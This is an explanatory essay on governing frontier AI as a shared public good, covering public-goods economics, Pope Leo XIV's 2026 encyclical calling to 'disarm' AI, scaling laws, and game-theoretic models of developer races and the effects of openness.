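# Governing AI as a shared public good: proposals to open, democratise or "disarm" frontier development

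## What a public good is, and what "disarming" AI would mean

People who see artificial intelligence (AI) as a shared public good think societies should govern the most powerful AI systems as something held in common, and not only as the products of the companies that build them. They propose different ways to do this. Some economists and technologists want developers to publish their models for anyone to copy, and others want governments to pay for public models and computing centres. Campaigners want citizens to have a say in how the systems behave, or want the state to regulate the leading firms or even own them. Pope Leo XIV joined them in May 2026, when he called on the world to "disarm" AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a book-length letter on the technology. He meant taking AI out of a race for dominance and out of the control of monopolies.

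Anyone who wants to govern AI as a public good has to deal with the fact that a few firms build the frontier models, at great expense. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. That takes data centres full of specialised chips, and whoever pays for the chips usually expects to decide who may use the model. Whether such a technology can be governed as something shared depends a good deal on what "shared" means, and the debate has at least four terms for it, which people often mix up.

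### Public goods, clubs, commons and the common good

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if its owner can shut people out at a reasonable cost. A sandwich is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A street lamp is a public good because it is neither. It lights the pavement for ten walkers as well as for one, and nobody can switch it off only for the person who did not pay. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. A state hospital belongs to the public, but its beds are not public goods in the economist's sense, because a bed occupied by one patient is unavailable to the next and the hospital could turn people away.

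Public goods raise a problem of payment, which the economist Paul Samuelson put in mathematical form in 1954. With a private good, each buyer stops at the point where one more unit is worth no more to that buyer than its price. With a public good everyone enjoys the same unit at once, so one has to add the benefits up, and the right amount to provide is the amount at which

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

where b₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, b₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, and c is what that unit costs. Suppose ten households would each value another lamp on their street at €30 a year, and the lamp costs €200 a year. It is worth €300 to the street, so the street should have it. But no household will buy it alone, and each does best if the other nine pay. This is the free-rider problem, and it is the usual argument for paying for lamps, defence and basic research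 out of taxes.

A club good is non-rival but excludable. One more viewer of a streamed film takes nothing from the others, but the streaming company can block anyone without a subscription. Blocking non-subscribers brings in the money that pays for the film, but it also excludes people who would have cost the company almost nothing to serve, which economists count as a waste. A model that only paying users can access is roughly a club good.

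The word "commons" describes who makes the rules for a good, not what the good is like. In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the village one of her main examples of people managing a shared resource without a private owner or a central government in charge. Grass is rival, and too many cows will ruin it, so the rule protects the supply. People can also run a commons for non-rival things, such as Wikipedia. Reading an article doesn't use it up, so the volunteer editors' rules protect quality rather than supply.

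The common good, finally, is a moral idea from Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV takes his definition from the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of bishops in the 1960s, which defined it as the whole set of social conditions that helps people and groups to fulfil themselves. He adds that it is not a total of individual benefits. Samuelson's rule does add up individual benefits, so the two ideas can lead to very different judgements. A free model that anyone could copy and run might pass the economist's tests and still damage the common good, if people mostly used it to spread lies during elections. A diagnostic system open only to licensed doctors would fail those tests but might serve the common good very well.

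### What an AI system is made of

The question of whether AI is a public good is too broad, because an AI system has several parts that behave differently.

| Part | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | Hardly, once they are public |
| Data | No | Easily for private records, with difficulty for text on the open web |
| Weights | No | Yes while the developer keeps them secret, no after release |
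| Compute (chips and data centres) | Yes | Yes |
| Inference (running the trained model) | Yes, once the chips are busy | Yes |

Methods are the part of AI that comes closest to a pure public good such as street lighting. A 2017 research paper introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and anyone who can follow the paper can build one. But a patent can restrict the use of a method, and a firm can keep one to itself by not publishing it, so a method becomes a public good only if someone chooses to make it one.

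Data is harder to classify. It is non-rival in the economist's sense, because copying a collection of text leaves the original intact. But a company that alone holds ten years of its customers' conversations has an advantage over its competitors, and it would lose that advantage by sharing the data, even though it would still have every record. Owners can also restrict access to data that used to be open, by blocking the programs that collect web pages or by going to court.

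Weights are just a file. As long as the file sits on the developer's own servers the developer can sell access and refuse whom it likes. After the developer has published it and thousands of people have downloaded it, no one can call it back. A single decision therefore turns a club good into something very like a public good, and the decision is for practical purposes permanent. (Developers who release weights often hold back the training data and code, so a model can be open to use and still closed to study.)

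A free model file can still be expensive to run. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk and downloads in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. To answer questions at a useful speed, however, a computer needs to hold the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so running the model takes at least 13 of them, and in practice more, to leave room for the text that users send. Chips of this kind sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. They also have to perform about two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses to produce a token, which is roughly a word. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which saves arithmetic but not much memory.

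Inference is only partly rival, because the same chips can work on many requests together. An extra request costs almost nothing until the chips are at capacity, and after that someone has to wait or buy more chips. Users don't all need to own chips, since companies rent them out and will run a published model for anyone who pays by the token. Because the weights are free, these companies compete mostly on the cost of running the model, which can push the price down a long way, but not to zero.

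A rural clinic may have the legal right to use a model's weights but no means of running the model. Publishing the weights removes the developer's power to refuse access, but it doesn't reduce the cost of chips and electricity. Any proposal to make AI "open to all" therefore has to specify which parts of AI it would open. For parts that are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, it also has to specify who pays and who gets access first.

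### What Leo argues

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. Maryann Cusimano Love's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Arms Control Association, 2026) ranks encyclicals among the highest forms of that teaching. Leo signed this one on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. He addressed it to everyone of goodwill as well as to Catholics. By then, Church leaders had been talking with executives from Google, LinkedIn and other firms for nearly a decade in meetings called the Minerva Dialogues, according to the United States bishops' conference (USCCB) report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

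The passage on disarming is hard to understand without the earlier argument about property. Catholic teaching holds that God gave the earth's goods to all of humanity, and that private property is legitimate but secondary to that purpose. This doctrine is called the universal destination of goods. In paragraph 67, Leo XIV extends it from soil and water to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He objects to a few people holding these things without adequate sharing, because that widens the gap between those who can take part in the digital economy and those who cannot. He does not rule out private ownership of them.

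Leo's list combines things that economists distinguish. If everyone uses an algorithm, its owner loses only income, but if everyone wants to use a data centre, someone has to ration it. The principle that the data centre exists for all doesn't determine how. A village might limit the number of cows on shared pasture, but Leo offers no equivalent rule for compute.

In paragraphs 71 and 72, Leo XIV uses the principle of subsidiarity to address who decides. It holds that higher authorities should not take over what families, associations and local bodies can do for themselves, and that people should make decisions as close as possible to those affected. Earlier popes had the state in mind as the higher authority. Leo XIV applies the principle to large technology companies, writing that they are the highest level in digital life because they hold the expertise, data and power to set terms. He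 comes nearest to policy here, asking for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and a way to appeal. He also wants states and international bodies to write rules that give schools, universities, religious institutions and local associations a voice.

This is an ingenious use of subsidiarity, though the doctrine has a fairly clear meaning for adopting AI and a much less clear one for developing it. A town can decide whether its schools will use a chatbot, but training a frontier model costs so much that it happens in only a few places, so the town cannot decide how it is done.

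Paragraph 107 is probably the most original part. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean trying to make a system act on the values its designers intend. Leo XIV replies that "a more moral AI is not enough" if a few people determine the morality. A company that trains a chatbot has to decide, for instance, how it will talk about euthanasia or a strike, and that choice is then built into the answers every user gets. Leo calls the result an invisible infrastructure. He wants people to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and test them against shared standards of justice, and he wants a politics that can slow things down so that communities have time to take part.

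In the following paragraph he argues that because many contributors produce data, the law should not leave its ownership wholly in private hands, and people should think creatively about managing it as "a common or shared good". This is the only place where he comes close to describing a commons in Ostrom's sense, though he does not say who would belong to the community or how it would enforce its rules. Supporters of data commons have tried to answer those questions.

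In paragraph 110, Leo XIV defines disarming AI as freeing it from the mentality of armed competition, which he finds in business and the pursuit of knowledge as well as in the military. He describes "a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", driven by the wish for commercial or geopolitical dominance. Disarming AI also means discrediting the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern, taking the technology away from monopolies, and opening it to debate so that it belongs again to the variety of human cultures. He says explicitly that this does not mean rejecting technology. He also says that regulation alone is not enough and that AI must become "welcoming and accessible".

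In that last phrase, Leo calls for opening the discussion. He does not mention releasing weights anywhere in the passage, so the phrase should not be read as an endorsement of open-weight models. A government could open the discussion of a model thoroughly, through hearings, audits and published rules, while keeping the weights private.

### The nuclear comparison, and a pause

Leo explained his choice of word when he presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May. He said in the address that he knew the word was strong and had picked it to attract attention and awaken consciences (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament, on the view that every great technical power needs moral discernment and "public control", and Leo said AI needs disarming "in a similar sense". He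 added that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, and that disarming is not enough because people must also build.

There are two comparisons here, one with the bomb and one with the power station. The comparison with the bomb supports the general claim that a dangerous technology should not be left to its owners, but it fits some parts of AI much better than others. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rival, hard to produce and possible for inspectors to count. Advanced chips are a little like that, but weights are not, because a government or a company could hand over one copy and keep another, and no inspector could be sure of having found them all. The remedies also differ. Leo objects to AI being in few hands, whereas governments have limited nuclear weapons largely by keeping them, and the knowledge behind them, in few hands, since literally opening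 up a weapon would mean proliferation.

Leo seems to want AI to bring wide benefit under common supervision, and the power station is the better model for that. The model dates back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority. Leo has continued to link AI with nuclear technology. The Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* reports that on 2 December he met Nobel peace laureates gathered in Rome to discuss nuclear threats, the climate crisis and AI, and encouraged them to help make AI an instrument of peace.

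The use of "disarm" has also shifted somewhat. On 30 October Leo spoke to AI researchers at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, had organised with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The Italian text, Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, cites paragraph 110 but uses it to make a narrower point. Leo said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control, and that "for this reason" AI must be disarmed. That sentence does not mention monopolies or datasets. He then urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Someone who had heard only this speech could reasonably think that disarming AI means taking it out of weapons, and a government could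 agree to that without doing anything about the commercial race.

It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether Pope Leo wants a pause in AI development. In September, several AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reported that two Catholic specialists in AI thought such calls worth heeding, and Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, wrote that the Pope had been talking about a pause long before that month's alarm. On 28 September, reporters on the papal plane asked him what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risk. He told them that he was not in a panic, but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and people needed to sit down and talk. *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press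 story carried by ABC News, adds that the encyclical had called for a slowdown of the technology.

In paragraph 106 Leo XIV defends, "at times", a slower pace in *adopting* AI. A hospital could wait two years before letting software rank its patients while laboratories carry on training models. The case for slowing development has to be inferred from what he says about politics in paragraph 107 and about the AI race in paragraph 110. That inference is reasonable, but he sets no threshold at which work should stop and no condition for starting again.

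### How well the argument stands up

Paragraphs 107 to 110 contain no institution, budget or policy on releasing models. Leo could answer that supplying these is not his job. At the launch, as the Holy See Press Office records, he said that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace the people who have expertise. That answer would be partly fair, since a licensing regime specified in May would have looked dated by December. Still, in the introduction he describes Catholic social teaching as offering concrete guidelines for action as well as principles, and the section on disarming does not provide them. He seems to have noticed the gap himself. In October he told the researchers that the ethical principles are largely known but that the institutions to put them into practice, above all international ones, are missing, and he called this perhaps the most urgent challenge.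 The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) led with that point. He said such institutions should provide shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm, but did not say who should set them up.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, offers a different defence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*. He reads the encyclical as an updated statement of corporate social responsibility, in line with the guiding principles on business and human rights that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. He does not see it as an attempt to attack or dismantle AI. On this reading, the institutions already exist and companies know what they should be doing. But the UN principles do not bind companies, and even a company that honestly examines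 its own conduct is still one of the few making decisions for many people. Scheffer's reading makes the encyclical more practical by leaving out most of what is distinctive in paragraph 107.

John Slattery, who directs an ethics centre at Duquesne University, complains in Commonweal that Leo XIV's encyclical does not distinguish generative AI, which produces text, images or video, from other kinds. A chess program, a video generator and the military targeting system Project Maven do not carry the same moral weight. Slattery finds the call to disarm powerful, but regrets that the encyclical does not mention the artists and writers whose work trains the models without credit or payment. Leo does say in paragraphs 97 to 99 that he will not give a full treatment or a single definition of AI, and he warns that any statement about it may soon be out of date. His remark that many contributors produce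 data is also relevant to the point about artists and writers, though it does not name them.

The criticism that the argument lumps different AI systems together still has some merit, because different systems need different remedies. A program that scores loan applicants is not part of any race for larger datasets. The people it harms need an explanation and an appeal, and Leo asks for both elsewhere. That race is between frontier models, where an appeals procedure would change very little. The argument is much clearer if "disarming" refers to frontier models and "accountability" to any system that makes decisions about people, but readers have to make that distinction themselves.

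Economists have an older objection, which Kenneth Arrow set out in 1962 for inventions in general. Knowledge costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to pass on. If everyone may use it freely, investors can't recover the cost and too little gets produced. If the inventor can charge for it, people who could have benefited go without. Leo's account of property deals with the second problem but hardly touches the first, which is how to fund an algorithm before there is anything to share. A frontier developer would say that the prospect of selling access paid for the training, and that a rule against keeping the weights private would mean fewer models to share. Arrow thought that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to pay for much invention, so his argument supports public funding and counts against compulsory sharing that comes without funding.

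President Donald Trump makes the pro-innovation case bluntly. According to ABC News, he has called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", blamed efforts to limit the technology on a conspiracy by his opponents, and often warned that the United States must stay ahead of China. Insults aside, he has a serious point that a country that leaves the race hands the lead to whoever stays in. Leo's answer in October was that people who see AI only as a race to be won look at the finishing line and forget those left behind. He may well be right about what is worth wanting, but his answer leaves open what a government should do if its rival keeps developing AI.

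People who worry about AI safety have found more to agree with. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said at the launch of the encyclical that it is a mistake to think computer scientists like him are best placed to handle AI. The Irish Times' *Pope Leo urges new rules to 'disarm' artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes his admission that commercial pressures "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". His testimony is useful because he works at one of the firms racing to develop AI, though it doesn't commit the firm to anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made similarly strong statements. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, notes that he has backed calls to slow frontier development and has warned against too much power in the hands of one person or company. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists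 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* records that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, both prominent in the safety field, attended the October meeting.

Leo and safety researchers agree more about racing than about sharing. In paragraph 107 Leo treats alignment mainly as a question of whose values a model should have. Safety researchers worry first about whether developers can reliably give a model any particular values at all. If they cannot, a fair vote on the values achieves little. Leo partly concedes this problem in paragraph 98, where he writes that even the designers have a limited understanding of how these systems work. He comes closer to the researchers' concern in his October remark that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control. A safety researcher could accept all of that and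 still want the weights of a dangerous model kept secret, under public control if need be, because a release cannot be undone.

Paragraph 110 also contains a tension that neither the critics nor the defenders quoted here address. Leo wants to end both the race and monopoly, but these aims can conflict, because a monopolist has nobody to race and ending its monopoly brings in more developers, each with a reason to hurry. The two aims are compatible only if something besides competition keeps the newcomers in check. Mutual restraint of that kind is itself a public good in Samuelson's sense, because everyone benefits from it, including a developer who ignores it.

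Several mechanisms could carry out parts of the call:

- developers can release the weights of their models, with more or less of the code and data behind them;
- governments can fund public models and computing power, and require what they fund to meet the existing standard for "digital public goods";
- contributors can pool training data under rules that they set themselves;
- assemblies or surveys of citizens can help decide how a model should behave;
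- competition law, utility-style regulation or public ownership can restrain the leading firms;
- countries can develop AI jointly, or agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

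## Why developers race, and whether openness slows them

Leo XIV complains of a race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets. This race is somewhat unusual, since companies in many industries compete hard without making their products many times bigger every few years. AI developers do so because researchers found around 2020 that a language model's error fell along a smooth curve as they enlarged the model and trained it on more text. The curve was so smooth that they could predict the result of an expensive training run from a few cheap ones.

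### Why size pays

Researchers call this error the loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and researchers report the average over many tokens. A loss of zero would mean the model assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token. A loss of 1.94 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.94 is roughly 7. That 7 is the model's perplexity, so loss is also called "log-perplexity".

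The scaling law relates the loss L to the number of parameters N (another word for weights) and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other constants depend on the training method and the data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values, the N term is about 0.08 and the D term about 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Adding parameters alone could lower the loss by at most about 0.08, so a developer who wants a much lower loss also needs more text.

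Training also takes a predictable amount of arithmetic, roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the sum of two operations per weight per token to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training Chinchilla therefore took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. One H100 chip working at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 47 years to do this, and a thousand would take 17 days.

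Doubling both the model's size and its training data quadruples the compute, but under DeepMind's constants it lowers the loss only from 1.94 to 1.89. Doubling both again lowers it to 1.85, at sixteen times the original compute. Developers pay for these small improvements partly because they matter more than they appear to. Lower loss has come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Developers also know roughly what result to expect, which is rare in research. Before a model is trained, a chief executive can tell investors how well it will predict text, though not what it will be able to do. Every rival can make the same forecast, and each knows that the others can.

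### What a limit on size would miss

Capping the size of training runs could slow such a race, but a fixed cap would probably become much less effective within a few years unless someone kept lowering it. The scaling law holds for a given method, and methods improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, meaning that the older data needed 12 times the compute for the same result, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient, nearly doubling every year. A developer held to Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ operations could then have achieved in 2025 what would have taken 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 2019. This comparison is only illustrative,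 because the largest runs in the study were some 59,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and gains at one scale may not carry over to another.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a fixed scaling law, the loss would fall more and more slowly if compute grew by a steady percentage. So OpenAI must have started to increase its compute much faster, or to use it much better, or both.

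The effect of a cap on size depends heavily on how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from accumulated research, and a chart of loss against release date can't separate the two. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and finally used computing power it already had to spare. If so, a cap would have blocked the larger runs but not the research. Outsiders would need to know the compute behind each model to settle the question.

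OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss be used to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how this would work. Each laboratory would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. A developer that found a more efficient method would reach the limit sooner, so the limit would not weaken over time as a cap on compute does. A METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that loss is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to compute for this reason.

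Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models such as o3. Kaplan's objections seem sound, even though he is chief science officer of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. A limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better methods.

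### A model of the race

Game theorists have tried to explain why a developer that thinks the pace is dangerous doesn't slow down alone. Several later papers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

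Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. The term e, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, because it replaces a rival's safe success with its own. Against that, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so

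s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.0067, which is worth 0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005. The added risk would bring an expected loss of 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, so the team would gain nothing from the change.

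If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level becomes s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, which for these two teams is x/2. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1.0 here, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters, and the leader chooses

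s = Δ/e, or 1 if that comes to more than 1

A leader with a capability of 1.2 facing a rival at 1.0 can afford a safety level of only 0.2. With any more, the rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. That leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a rival at 0.2 instead, the same leader could be completely safe. Averaged over all the possible gaps, the risk is 52 per cent. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for μ = 1.5:

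| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that might already be well ahead has little reason to take risks. Hostility between teams matters at least as much as what they know. Halving it eliminates the risk under ignorance and makes full knowledge slightly safer than private knowledge, rather than more dangerous.

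More teams generally mean more danger, so Leo's wish to end the race conflicts with his wish to end monopoly. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill counts for much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. The authors still think merging teams is the more useful advice.

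*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some versions of the model, consolidation can improve outcomes, and so can cautious public entry, which is relevant to proposals for a publicly owned laboratory.

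### When knowing more helps

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes in its model. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead counts. In a race between two states, a state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10.

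This changes whether openness makes the race safer. Rivals who learn that they are far apart still take fewer risks, and those who learn that they are close still cut corners on safety. But when luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains them little, so the first effect is larger. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that.

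The historical cases are suggestive. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the true Soviet position might have calmed that race. Sputnik, launched in 1957, proved that the Soviet Union had a real but narrow lead, and it sped up the American satellite programme. But these cases were picked to illustrate the theory, and the United States could easily have built a thousand missiles even if it had known the true Soviet position.

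Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is probably decisive when the competitors are confident about the key technical quantities, as atomic scientists were by 1942 about how much uranium a bomb needed. Scaling laws give AI developers some confidence of this kind, at least about pretraining. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, similarly finds that certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a mutual pause rational in more cases.

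All these models concern what developers know about how good their rivals are. Openness looks much better when it lets developers know whether a rival has stopped. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get.

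One model has two firms, each of which advances its technology until it chooses to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Early on, another month of development might raise a firm's future profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent risk of losing them all, so the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, the gain might be 1 per cent and the risk 2 per cent, and the firm would want to stop only if its rival stopped too.

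If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by the time they reach that later stage, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, it can be rational for both to race until disaster. When a firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can even backfire, since it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also show that competition is only part of the problem, since in every equilibrium the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

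A laboratory might do more good by letting others verify that it has halted a training run than by publishing its test scores. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, so laboratories could not freely arrange this among themselves, and states would need something like a treaty.

### What each kind of openness does

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes several kinds of openness, and the later models allow a more precise account of some of them.

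He argues that openness about capabilities lets governments and the public prepare, but may make the race worse. The models above suggest that disclosing test results does the least harm while the outcome still depends largely on luck, and the most when two developers are close to each other and near the goal.

Bostrom argues that publishing methods would make the race closer, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data. The race would also become even more of a contest for chips and datasets, which is what Leo wants to end. Bostrom's main worry is that a close race removes the option of pausing. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can start only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful developer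 if it paused to do the same.

Two further results support him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states and finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing that helps it catch up could therefore remove this restraint. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike. But in its model firms may also delay, to learn from a rival that deploys first.

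Releasing weights has two opposing effects on the leader's safety. It helps followers catch up, which narrows the gap Δ, and it may make losing less harmful, which lowers e. In the public-knowledge version of the 2013 model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so it falls if Δ shrinks by a larger proportion than e and rises if e shrinks by more. For example, a gap of 0.4 and a harm from losing of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5. If a release halves the gap and lowers the harm to 0.6, safety drops to 0.33. If it halves the gap but lowers the harm to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

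Whether openness slows a race probably depends on who is racing. A country that comes second loses much less if its hospitals and schools can run the winner's model without asking permission. A company in the same position gains little from a free copy, because its customers have one too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* supports the idea that openness could slow a race between states, because a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Bostrom makes a similar point about any developer that expects to share fully in the benefits even if it loses. He adds that the expectation has to be credible, and a laboratory's openness today does not make it so if the laboratory is free to close tomorrow.

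Sharing can also be conditional. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some technical discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous line of technology. Under some conditions, both sides have reason to keep the agreement. A leader that releases its discoveries unconditionally can no longer offer them in exchange for such a promise. Delaying a release is also valuable if it lets defenders use a model before attackers do. In *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), that value depends on whether attackers can find a substitute, how many defenders get early access and whether they deploy their defences.

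Openness seems easiest to justify for safety work. Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques is plainly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get constant feedback on how well their systems perform but much less on how safe they are, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders can help correct that.

Warnings about danger are hard to separate from news of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned that they had software to patch, but competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this situation. A laboratory with verified evidence of a hazard decides whether to publish it, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. In the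 model, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up.

Rewarding laboratories for warnings can also cause more sprints. Over a wide range of cases in Ding's model, doubling the total benefit a laboratory gets from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a sprint, so sprints become four times as frequent. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one can reduce the number of sprints per public warning. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to make a shared accident less likely, its voluntary warnings lower the overall risk even after counting the rival's response, so Ding doesn't conclude that laboratories should keep quiet.

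### Do real competitors behave like this?

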